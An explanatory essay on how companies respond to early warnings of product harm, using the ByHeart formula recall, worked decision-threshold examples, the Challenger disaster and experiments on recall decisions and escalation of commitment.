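# How corporate leaders respond to early warning signals of product harm

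## Early warnings of product harm and the decision they force

Product harm is injury or loss that a product, or the way people use it, causes to users or others. An early warning signal is information that reaches a company and suggests that a product may cause harm, before anyone has established that it does. Companies often have such signals long before they act on them. Research on how corporate leaders respond draws on management science, psychology, official investigations and companies' internal documents, and now includes companies that build artificial intelligence.

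Usually, a few reports of harm arrive, nobody knows the cause, and someone with authority has to decide whether to act, investigate or wait.

ByHeart, a small American maker of infant formula, faced this decision in November 2025. ByHeart (2025) said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had notified it on 7 November of an estimated 83 cases of infant botulism since August. In this rare and potentially fatal illness, bacterial spores colonise the gut and release a nerve toxin. Thirteen of the infants had at some point received ByHeart formula. No ByHeart product had tested positive, and the company noted that there was no historical precedent for formula causing the disease. The next day it recalled two batches "out of an abundance of caution". According to the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025), however, the agency had recommended the recall that day because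 of the number and severity of cases and a strong epidemiological signal.

By 10 November the signal was stronger. Of 84 infants treated for botulism since August, 36 had consumed some powdered formula, and 15 of those had consumed ByHeart, a brand with about 1% of US formula sales. If ByHeart's product were no riskier than its rivals', the expected number among the 36 would be less than one. A California state laboratory had also found preliminary evidence of the bacterium in an opened can. The FDA asked for a wider recall, and on 11 November ByHeart recalled all its products. The final count was 48 cases. All the infants were hospitalized, and none died.

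### What counts as a signal, and what a company can do about it

Early warnings of product harm can come from customer complaints, injury reports, test results, quality control data, expert reports, scientific studies, lawsuits and information from other firms, all of which are mentioned in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's reporting rules (CPSC, 2019). They can also come from staff objections and usage data, the records a company keeps of how people use its product.

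Early warnings vary considerably in quality. A complaint is easy to make and may be mistaken. A laboratory test is more controlled but can miss a hazard, and the FDA warned that a negative result did not rule out botulism bacteria in formula. An engineer who objects may understand the product better than anyone and still have no data. Most of these warnings reach the manufacturer first. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, a study of US car-defect investigations by Damavandi and Astvansh, found that the regulator held an average of 44 complaints when it opened a case, while the manufacturer held 222.

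A company that receives an early warning can issue a full recall (repairing, replacing or refunding the product), redesign the product, pause sales or development, warn users, or do nothing. It can also disclose what it knows to a regulator while it continues to investigate. US law requires this disclosure for consumer products, even if no one has been injured. According to the CPSC, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If it is unsure whether the information qualifies, it can investigate first, but this should normally take no more than 10 working days. Disclosure commits a company to much less than a recall does, because many reports lead to no corrective action.

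Even a recall may not end the exposure. The FDA sent warning letters to four large retailers in December 2025 for leaving recalled ByHeart formula on their shelves, and it was still receiving reports of the cans in shops in late January.

### Two ways to be wrong

A company that acts on a false alarm destroys good stock, frightens customers and may take a useful product away from people who need it, while one that misses a real harm leaves its users exposed. Because companies must decide before the evidence is complete, no rule can eliminate both errors, and a rule that reduces one will generally increase the other.

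Missing a real warning can do enormous harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes how the Japanese chemical company Chisso released methylmercury into Minamata Bay, poisoning people who ate the fish. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and attributed it to factory effluent, yet Chisso kept using the process that produced the effluent until 1968. By 2011 there were 2,273 officially recognised patients. False alarms can also hurt people. In their chapter of the same work, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner count the US response to swine flu in 1976 as a false alarm that led to some unintended deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

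Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and concluded that only four were false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Their strict test for a false alarm required both government action and high confidence among scientists that the suspected risk did not exist. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. This objection has merit, but the tally is still good evidence that many famous "false alarms" were not false alarms. However, it does not show what share of all warnings prove false, and it covers governments, whose incentives differ from a manufacturer's.

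Manufacturers sometimes underreact to early warnings of product harm and sometimes overreact. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Product recall decisions need balance to prevent overreacting* reports research on medical devices by Ujjal Mukherjee and Kingshuk Sinha. They found that larger firms with diverse product ranges tended to underreact to user reports, while reports of severe events made overreaction more likely.

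### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any complaints arrive, that a new product is defective. A sound product draws 2 complaints a month on average, and a defective one draws 6. Five complaints arrive in the first month.

If complaints come independently of one another at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of k complaints when the average is m is e^−m × m^k / k!. Five complaints have a probability of about 3.6% if the product is sound and 16.1% if it is defective. The ratio of the second probability to the first, called the likelihood ratio, is e^−4 × 3^5, or about 4.5. Multiplying the initial odds of a defect, 1 to 9, by this ratio gives updated odds of roughly 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%.

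Whether a 33% chance of a defect justifies acting depends on the cost of acting and the harm it would prevent. Suppose acting costs $20 million whether or not the defect exists, and prevents $100 million of harm if it does. Waiting then has an expected loss of $33 million, which is more than the cost of acting, so the company should act. The two are equal at a probability of 20%. This is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a decision-maker judges that acting is worth its cost.

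Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Here H is 20 million and B is 80 million (the harm prevented, less the cost of acting), which again gives 20%.

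If the company would bear only 40 million of the harm, in lawsuits and lost sales, and injured people and their insurers would bear the rest, B falls to 20 million and the threshold rises to 50%. At 33%, the company waits, even though nobody there has misread or ignored the evidence.

| Complaints in the first month | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a defect | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 50% |
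|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 5% | wait | wait |
| 4 | 1.5 | 14% | wait | wait |
| 5 | 4.5 | 33% | act | wait |
| 6 | 13.4 | 60% | act | act |
| 7 | 40 | 82% | act | act |

A company that acts at five complaints will recall 5.3% of sound products in the first month and miss 28.5% of defective ones. If it waits for a sixth complaint, false alarms fall to 1.7% and misses rise to 44.6%.

A conventional significance test would also get this case wrong. The chance that a sound product draws five or more complaints is 5.3%, just above the customary 5% cut-off, so an analyst using it would report no significant problem. The cut-off does not account for how serious each error would be. *Regulator Loss Functions and Hierarchical Modeling for Safety Decision Making* (2017) makes the same criticism of standard surveillance of medical devices and proposes weighing the consequences of each error in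 the analysis.

*Optimal Decision Rules for Product Recalls* (Sezer and Haksöz, 2012) gives a fuller version from the seller's side. The seller can refund the price P at any time, but must pay a much larger sum K per item if an inspection exposes the fault first. As items wear out, the seller learns how long each one lasted and updates the probability of a fault. The cheapest policy is to recall once that probability passes a threshold. In the simplest case, with a single item whose life a fault would shorten and no interest, the threshold is P/K divided by the chance that an inspection catches the fault. If P is 20 and K is 100, the threshold is 20% when inspections always succeed and 50% when they catch only 40% of faults. So a seller who expects a defect to go undetected has the same reason to wait as one who would bear only part of the harm.

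A company can also investigate. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, set two thresholds instead of one: a doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests only between them. For a company, these zones correspond to waiting, acting and investigating. A second month of complaints would serve as a crude test. Two more complaints would lower the probability of a defect to about 7%, and five more would raise it to 69%. Four more would leave it at 42%, and the company with the 50% threshold would wait again. If the defect is real, each month of this testing brings further injuries to users.

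These figures depend on the 10% starting point, which in practice somebody has to guess. With a starting point of 1%, the same five complaints yield a probability of only 4%. ByHeart's remark about historical precedent was a reasonable argument of this kind, up to a point, but 15 of 36 cases coming from a brand with 1% of the market would outweigh most doubts.

### Delay and the burden of proof

Response delay is the time between when a company first learns of a possible harm and when it acts. By its own account, ByHeart issued its first recall one day after learning of the possible harm and its full recall four days after. The earliest illness in the outbreak began on 9 August, three months before, but that interval is the time the outbreak took to come to light. It would count as ByHeart's delay only if the company knew of the cases earlier than it says.

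A company's awareness of a product hazard is hard to date because it builds up gradually and in different departments. Regulators therefore set the date by convention, as the FDA does with the defect awareness date in its recall records. Under the CPSC (2014) rules, the duty to report may arise with the first information about a potential hazard, and firms should not wait until they are certain. After 10 working days, the agency presumes that a company knows what a diligent investigation would have found. In its *Required Report Information*, the CPSC also asks firms when and how they obtained the information, which gives later investigators a date to check.

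Disagreement over how much evidence is enough may also cause delay. The burden of proof is the rule, written or not, on whether a product must be shown safe to continue or shown dangerous to stop. It has a large effect on the action threshold. A manager who wants proof of danger may wait until harm is nearly certain, while one who wants proof of safety may stop on modest suspicion. The CPSC's advice to companies, "when in doubt, report", sets a very low burden, but only for reporting. The FDA can require a new warning when there is "reasonable evidence" that a drug causes a hazard, though *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that "reasonable" is open to interpretation.

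Both standards appeared in the ByHeart case. The FDA asked for a recall based on the pattern of illness alone. In a statement on 11 November, quoted by Food Safety Magazine, ByHeart stressed that neither it nor the authorities had found the bacterium in any unopened can, but it recalled all its formula that day. Eight days later, the company reported that 5 of 36 samples had tested positive.

### Why the record misleads

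Once people know how a case ended, hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was and old warnings seem clearer than they were. During the outbreak, the FDA released earlier inspection reports on ByHeart's plants, two of which had been cited for deficiencies in manufacturing practice. When the FDA finished its outbreak inspections in 2026, it had found the bacterium in a powdered milk ingredient and nothing else in ByHeart's facilities that could explain the illnesses, and the search for the root cause was still going on. Hindsight can make the earlier citations look like the warning that everyone missed, even though these findings don't establish that.

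The other problem is selection on the outcome, which means studying only cases that ended badly and so never counting the warnings that proved false. Among 1,000 products like the one in the example, 100 of them defective, about 48 will draw exactly five complaints in the first month, and about 32 of those 48 will not be defective. A researcher who starts from lawsuits and disasters will find the 16 defective products but miss the other 32, because the companies that waited and were right left no scandal to study. The researcher may then conclude that five complaints are a clear sign of danger, even though two in three products with that many complaints had no defect.

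The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* was one-sided because it included only cases of missed harm. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

The remedy is to start with the warnings and follow each one to its outcome. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* does this for European medicines by including signals that regulators closed without action. Damavandi and Astvansh do the same for cars. In their data, the US regulator closed 577 investigations between 2009 and 2021, and 268 of them led to no recall. Those 268 were not necessarily false alarms, since an investigator may close a file for lack of evidence even when the defect is real.

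## Theories of why organisations respond late

Leaders may respond late to an early warning because they never understood it, or because they understood it and expected to gain by waiting. Most of the theories come from sociologists and management researchers and concern the first possibility. They differ on where the signal gets lost, and therefore on what investigators should find inside a company that was slow to act.

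### Warnings that come to look normal

The idea that disasters build up slowly goes back to the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the public inquiries into three major disasters and found common features, including rigid beliefs within institutions, distracting "decoy" problems and neglect of complaints from outside. In his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, he called this build-up "incubation".

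Turner's theory of disaster incubation starts with an organisation that has settled beliefs about its hazards, and precautions to match. When events do not fit those beliefs, staff overlook them or explain them away, often because a more familiar problem is taking up their time. They also dismiss outsiders who complain as ill-informed. These events accumulate, sometimes for years, until a trigger sets off the disaster, and the beliefs change only afterwards. According to *Disaster Incubation*, a short introduction to Turner's work, people may know of the warnings but treat them with neglect or fatalism.

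If Turner is right, investigators should find that various departments and outsiders each had part of the information, but nobody had enough of it to see the danger. MIT Sloan's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* cites the recall of millions of Firestone tyres from drivers of Ford Explorers as an example.

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in 1986 when an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket, failed. O-rings had shown erosion since the second shuttle flight, and the American sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history.

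Vaughan uses the term normalization of deviance for the gradual acceptance of abnormal results as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers had not expected any erosion of the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster joints. When they first found some, the shuttle had come back safely, so they treated it as an anomaly, decided the joint had enough redundancy, and flew again. That decision became a precedent for the next one. As erosion recurred, they came to expect it and widened the range they considered acceptable. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage would follow a bad one, which made it seem that the engineers had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually, erosion was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

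A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger. If each flight had carried an independent 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38%. At a 1% risk, it would have been 79%. The record should therefore have only roughly doubled the odds that the risk was 1% rather than 4%.

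Senior managers did not stop the slide, because they relied on the same engineers for information. NASA's Flight Readiness Review was formal, adversarial and open to all, but it relied on the conclusions that project groups passed up. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure obscured how serious the problem was, although no individual hid it. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run independent tests. Schedules and budgets left no time or money for a thorough analysis of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

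Many scholars had instead blamed groupthink, the pressure to agree within a close-knit group, at a teleconference the evening before the Challenger launch. Vaughan replied that the call involved 34 people, some of whom did not know one another, according to Roberto's *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (2008). If normalization of deviance explains a late response, the records should show staff openly discussing the anomaly over a long period and relaxing their limits step by step. The organisation should still act on obvious dangers, as NASA did when it halted flights over a cracked fuel duct.

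### Ambiguous threats and the recovery window

Normalization requires an organisation to have seen similar warnings before, but organisations can also play down new kinds of warning. An ambiguous threat is a sign that may or may not point to serious harm. In *Facing ambiguous threats*, Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson (2006) based their account of such threats on NASA's response to the foam that struck the shuttle Columbia in 2003. In an earlier chapter with two colleagues, they called the period between such a sign and the accident the recovery window, because people can still prevent the harm during that time.

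*Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance*, in The Systems Thinker, explains that people first filter out subtle threats, then hold on to their initial view and look for information and experts to confirm it. In 1949, for example, a wildfire killed thirteen firefighters at Mann Gulch, Montana, after the crew took it for a routine fire that they would contain by ten the next morning. Roberto describes the organisational theorist Karl Weick's argument that the crew read one another's behaviour as confirmation when their leader went off to eat supper and a crew member stopped to take photographs.

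People with doubts may keep quiet in a meeting if dissent feels unsafe, and the meeting's structure can keep them away from the decision-maker. In Miller's *Ambiguous Threats*, Edmondson calls the usual result a "confirmatory response", which comes naturally and makes people feel better. By the time the warning sign is clear, it may be too late to recover.

If this theory is right, the same managers will act promptly when a danger is obvious, and they will act earlier on unclear signs if somebody is assigned to investigate them. Some hospitals let nurses call a rapid response team when a patient shows early signs of a possible cardiac arrest. According to CBS News' *Facing Ambiguous Threats*, a summary of the 2006 article, these teams dramatically reduced cardiac arrests at some hospitals. The summary gives no figures, or results for the other hospitals.

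### Attention, and what reaches the top

A warning can also go unheeded because it reaches managers in a meeting held for another purpose. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argues that what decision-makers do depends on which issues and possible responses they attend to. Their attention depends on the situation they are in, which is shaped by the firm's rules, resources and relationships. A meeting's agenda, length, location and membership all affect what they attend to. Suppose complaints about a product appear only as a line in a quarterly report on warranty costs. The managers who meet to discuss the report are trying to control costs, so they look for a cheaper repair and don't ask whether the product is dangerous.

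Part of Ocasio's evidence comes from experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in a clean place than in a dirty one, and least where there was a single piece of litter, apparently because it drew their attention to the norm against littering. These experiments did not study corporate decisions, and Ocasio describes the theory as preliminary and its mechanisms as quite general. But the theory can be tested. If it is right, the response to the same evidence should depend on the channel it enters, even if incentives stay the same.

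Even in the right meeting, executives depend on what other people tell them. March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993), used the term uncertainty absorption for what happens when staff draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a defect at 33%, as in the earlier worked example, and reports that the product is probably sound. A manager then tells the executives that there is no known defect. Both statements are true, but an executive who would have acted at 20% now sees no reason to. If this is why companies delay, the wording of their internal reports should become more certain at each higher level of management, with no new evidence to justify it.

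Staff may also withhold warnings entirely. Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, trace this to top managers who fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers centralise decisions, rarely ask for views and react badly to unwelcome ones. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, sometimes on weak evidence, such as a colleague who disagreed and then missed a promotion. Management may mistake their silence for agreement.

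Silence seems to be common. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Morrison and Milliken found that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* gives the same percentage in its summary of a 2003 study based on 40 interviews. These figures cover workplace concerns of every kind and do not show how often people withhold safety warnings.

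If silence is the cause, junior staff should have known of the danger while executives did not, and a safe anonymous channel should quickly bring up long-held concerns. Silence alone cannot explain the delay over the space shuttle's O-rings, because the erosion was widely known at NASA.

### Rigidity under threat

A more alarming warning may not bring faster action, although most of these accounts imply that it should. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argue in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that people who perceive a threat to their vital interests take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, which pushes them towards the response they know best. A company used to defending its products in court might therefore respond to reports of injury by hiring more lawyers.

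How an organisation responds to a threat depends largely on where people think it comes from. In theory, if they blame an outside source and expect to win, they will unite behind their leaders and ignore dissent. If they blame their own failings, or expect to lose, they will become less cohesive, dissent will appear and control will become looser. A company that attributes injuries to careless customers should therefore respond more rigidly than one that suspects its own design. The response may also depend on whether leaders label an issue a threat or an opportunity.

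Rigidity can help when the problem is familiar, because the practised response, such as a routine recall, may be the right one. Staw and colleagues expected rigidity to make matters worse under radical change, when earlier lessons no longer apply. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that later writers have nonetheless linked rigidity mainly with bad outcomes.

Threat-rigidity theory has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Staw and colleagues reviewed existing research, and their evidence on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed later work and found that it had neglected the theory's assumptions and done little to develop it. Evidence that a company consulted fewer people and sources as the perceived threat grew would be good support for the theory.

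### Delay that pays

The deterrence account comes from the economics of crime and assumes that leaders understand the warnings and know roughly how likely the harm is. They compare the cost of acting with what the company can expect to pay if it waits, allowing for the chance that nobody traces the harm to the company, and they wait if waiting is cheaper. Some economists have argued that DuPont's decision in 1984 to keep using the chemical PFOA was rational in this sense. Ocasio offers the attention-based view as an alternative to such rational-choice theories.

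Suppose acting costs a company C and would prevent harm H. If the harm occurs, it is traced to the company with probability q, and the company then pays for a share s of it t years later. If the company discounts future money at a yearly rate r, acting is cheaper than not acting once the probability of harm exceeds C(1 + r)^t / (qsH).

In the earlier example, a company that was certain to pay for all the harm immediately had a threshold for acting of 20%. If there is only an even chance that anyone traces the harm to the company, the threshold rises to 40%. If payment is also ten years away and the discount rate is 7%, the threshold rises to 79%. A court would have to charge the company nearly four times the harm whenever it was caught to bring the threshold back to 20%. An executive who expects to leave before the company pays has even less reason to act.

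If this account is right, companies' documents should contain realistic private estimates of the harm alongside estimates of cost and liability. Companies should also respond sooner when penalties rise or harm becomes easier to trace, even if nobody learns anything new about the product.

A slow response alone does not show whether a company failed to take a warning seriously or delayed deliberately to protect its sales. The CBS News summary describes Merck's early handling of its painkiller Vioxx as a failure to take unclear data on cardiovascular risk seriously, but a company protecting its sales might have behaved in the same way. Merck has maintained that it acted responsibly. A public statement that contradicts a company's private estimate of the risk would be better evidence of calculation than delay is.

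### Better information or different incentives

If leaders fail to understand warnings, better information should help. Morrison and Milliken recommend anonymous channels and rewards for employees who report sensitive information. Antwerp Management School's *Houston we have a problem* (2020), which draws on the recovery-window research, advises leaders to give a task force a clear mandate to analyse the threat. Vaughan describes a more ambitious proposal to give NASA a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

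Leaders who delay for profit already have the information. They need a reason to act on it, such as heavier penalties, a higher chance of detection or personal liability.

The wrong remedy could make matters worse. Heavier penalties make bad news more threatening, so managers may discourage it further and staff may write less down. If a company's leaders already know of the harm, an anonymous reporting channel will do little except create records that the company might have to hand over if injured people sue.

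Vaughan is sceptical of another common remedy, replacing the people involved. After Challenger, the NASA managers responsible for the flawed decisions transferred or took early retirement, yet the pattern recurred with Columbia.

The two explanations overlap, because incentives affect what leaders find out. NASA's schedule and budget discouraged the analysis that might have revealed the danger. In Ocasio's theory, rewards direct managers' attention to the issues that the firm values most. A company can also decline to pay for a test that might give an unwelcome result, and its executives can then truthfully say that they did not know. Changing incentives may therefore help even where nobody weighed the harm against the profit from delay. Better information alone, however, will not move a leader who already understands the harm and is profiting from the delay.

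### Theories built from disasters

The main objection to many of these theories is that they are based on cases selected because they ended in disaster. Turner worked from disaster inquiries, Vaughan from Challenger, and Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson largely from Columbia. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and most of these anomalies never destroyed a shuttle. Engineers presumably came to accept many of them just as they accepted O-ring erosion, and were right to. Unless somebody counts those cases, it is hard to tell normalization of deviance from ordinary learning. Vaughan acknowledges the related problem that, after Columbia, people tended to overlook the mistakes that NASA's earlier reforms had prevented.

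This objection applies less to Ocasio, Morrison and Milliken, and Staw and colleagues, who relied more on psychology, interviews and research on stress. But that evidence relates only indirectly to decisions about dangerous products.

Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe draw on research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which face serious hazards every day but rarely have accidents. In their account, people in these organisations treat small failures as possible signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, watch day-to-day operations closely, prepare to recover from errors and defer to expertise over rank. Turner and Vaughan found nearly the opposite before disasters. This contrast makes Turner and Vaughan's theories more credible, since it suggests that the habits they blame are not present in every organisation. *Reexamining threat rigidity*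 (2009) adds that high-reliability principles can also make emergency responses less rigid.

The reply only partly succeeds, because researchers chose these organisations for their good safety records, which is also selection on the outcome. A stronger test would be to look for organisations that had the same habits and still failed. The sociologist Charles Perrow would expect to find some. As Roberto explains, Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so closely linked that small problems spread quickly. Critics reply that these systems are hard to identify.

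A manufacturer's leaders also have less information and weaker incentives to act than an aircraft carrier's crew, because the manufacturer's customers are far away and may fall ill years later. The crew can see a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not, and may die in an accident.

| Theory | Where the signal is lost | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incubation of disasters | Between groups that each hold a piece of it | Scattered warnings and dismissed outside complaints, over years |
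| Normalization of deviance | In repeated judgments that the anomaly is acceptable | Open discussion of the anomaly and limits that loosen step by step |
| Ambiguous threats | In the first interpretation of an unclear sign | Prompt action on obvious dangers but not on unclear ones |
| Limited attention | In a channel set up for another purpose | Different responses to the same evidence in different channels |
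| Uncertainty absorption | In summaries passed up the hierarchy | Growing confidence at each level without new evidence |
| Organisational silence | Before staff report it | Long-held concerns that emerge once speaking up is safe |
| Threat rigidity | In a narrowed circle of decision-makers | Fewer people and sources consulted as the perceived threat grows |
| Deterrence | Nowhere: leaders understand it and wait | Realistic private estimates of harm, and shorter delays when penalties rise |

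## Experiments on how managers judge ambiguous warnings

Experiments avoid selection on the outcome because the researcher writes the warning instead of starting from a disaster. Participants read the same facts except for one feature, which the researcher varies at random, so a difference in their decisions must come from that feature or from chance. The drawback is that most of these decisions are about imaginary products.

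### The recall experiment

In *The decision to recall*, Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) ran the experiment closest to the situation a company faces when it gets an early warning. Their participants were 167 managers at a Fortune 500 medical device firm. Such managers have a lot of discretion because companies issue nearly all medical recalls voluntarily and the FDA does not clearly specify how to weigh the criteria.

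In an experiment, managers judged how likely they would be to recall a defective device. They rated a recall as less likely if a physician could detect the defect before using the device, and more likely if they understood the defect's root cause.

Press accounts describe the follow-up studies differently. According to the paper, one was a replication with 614 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The other, with 372 more people, looked for the judgments behind the effects. HealthExec combined them and reported two replications with 986 people, while Becker's Hospital Review mentioned only the 614.

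In the second study, detectability affected the decision partly through how much harm participants expected patients to suffer and partly through how costly they thought a recall would be. Expected harm mattered more than expected cost. Knowing the root cause also affected the decision through perceived cost. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main effects because researchers usually measure such judgments rather than assign them at random. It also comes from online workers, who may think about recall costs differently from managers.

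In an article for The Conversation, Ball calls the reliance on physicians a bias and writes that the managers were unaware of it. But some reliance is reasonable. In the earlier worked example, if physicians would catch 60% of the defective devices anyway, the $20 million recall would prevent only $40 million of harm instead of $100 million, and the action threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. Managers would be wrong, however, to assume that physicians will notice every detectable defect.

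### Waiting for the root cause

In Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018), Shah says the root-cause effect occurs because most of these managers are technically minded and want to know why a product failed before they do something expensive. The FDA does not require them to know the cause before they act.

Knowing the cause can make a recall much cheaper. Suppose engineers trace a suspected fault to a part used in only a quarter of the devices. The company can then prevent the same harm by recalling that quarter for $5 million instead of recalling everything for $20 million. This lowers the threshold for a recall from a 20% chance of a defect to 5%. A manager who puts the chance at 10% should hold off before engineers trace the part and order the recall afterwards, even if the chance is still 10%.

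Nobody knows how long it will take to find the root cause, and users remain exposed in the meantime. If ByHeart had waited to learn the root cause, it would have kept selling its formula for months.

The managers also took a three-question test of whether they rely on intuition or stop to reflect. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents but actually costs five. Managers who scored higher recalled products less often. According to Ball, reflective people may suffer from "analysis-paralysis" and look for too much data. But reflectiveness can't be assigned at random, so something else about these managers may explain the difference. Fewer recalls are also not necessarily worse, since some recalls are unnecessary.

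### Near misses

A near miss gives a company a warning without an injury. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations waste these warnings because they count near misses as successes. In one of their experiments, people rated a project manager whose project had survived by luck much like one whose project had succeeded without a near miss. They apparently judged the outcome rather than the decisions that led to it.

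In another experiment, everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. The researchers also had students run the daily operations of a simulated vehicle, gave them estimates of the damage to its wheels, and paid them according to their results.

Dillon and Tinsley explain these results by distinguishing the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. Someone can accept that the chance of failure is 40% and still feel safer after hearing that earlier attempts turned out fine. If so, giving managers more accurate statistics may not change what they do. This process in individuals could help produce normalization of deviance in organisations.

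One objection is that surviving a risk can be evidence that it is small, so people who do not fully trust the stated odds have some reason to lower their estimate. This objection is weaker when the near miss also reveals a fault. Suppose a model of phone charger has a 10% chance of being defective. A sound charger overheats once in 1,000 uses, and a defective one once in 100. A customer's charger overheats on its first use but starts no fire, because it is lying on a stone floor. The overheating multiplies the odds of a defect by ten, raising the probability from 10% to about 53%. The absence of a fire should not lower this figure, because the floor has nothing to do with whether the charger is defective. A manager who records the event as "no injury, no damage" may leave the estimate at 10%, or even reduce it.

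How people interpret a near miss affects how much risk they take afterward. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about a hurricane and about an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risk, but those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more cautious. A company could therefore ask staff who report an incident to describe what would have happened with slightly worse luck. The wording of the report may matter, as gain and loss wording does in other decisions.

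### Escalation of commitment

The person who receives a warning is often the one who approved the product. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue a course of action, or put more into it, after bad results.

In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a financial officer. Some chose which of two company divisions would receive $10 million for development, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All then saw five years of results in which the chosen division either recovered, or declined further while the other improved. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it decline gave it more money than any other group did. The original effect sizes were 0.49 standard deviations for responsibility and 0.55 for the results.

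Later attempts to repeat this experiment have produced much less clear results. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) followed the original procedure closely with 400 online participants. The table shows the average amount of the $20 million that participants gave to the division that had received the first investment.

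| Results of the first investment | Participant had chosen the division | Another officer had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People favoured their own earlier choice, but no more so when it was failing. The difference in funding was $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones, or about 0.5 and 0.3 standard deviations. Participants who had made a failing choice gave it less than half of the new money. Dhanda and colleagues describe these results as partial support for the original finding.

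Even this difference may reflect the opinions people started with rather than a need to justify themselves. People who choose a division presumably see something good in it, while many of those who inherit the choice would have preferred the other division.

*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who invested more in whichever division was doing better. Scores on the cognitive reflection test made no difference either. However, the study left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. The omission was reasonable, since writing the justification could also have made the choice easier to remember. An executive who has defended a product in writing may still be more like Staw's students than the Polish participants.

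In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) tested escalation of commitment under the standard rules of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. Overall, the evidence that people remain somewhat attached to their own choices is stronger than the evidence that failure makes them invest more.

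Observers may also reward persistence. In Dorison, Umphres and Lerner's *Staying the Course* (2021), participants read about a chief executive who had finished 90% of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. They rated the executive as more trustworthy for completing the inferior product than for abandoning it. In a second experiment, people entrusted 29% more money to someone who continued. An executive who stops a project may therefore lose trust, even if stopping is right. However, the product was only uncompetitive, and observers might be less impressed by someone who persisted with a dangerous one.

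If responsibility for the original decision is part of the problem, a company could give the later decision to somebody else. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. For product warnings, someone other than the executive who approved the launch would decide whether to recall the product. That person would still need to know enough about the product to judge the warning, and might depend on the first executive for that information.

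### From experiments to executives

Short written scenarios leave out most of what weighs on real executives, including their careers, their money, their colleagues and their lawyers. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because a real manager might recall a product sooner for fear of lawsuits or wait for fear of losing a bonus. Scenarios also put the warning directly in front of the participant, whereas in a company it may be one line in a long report.

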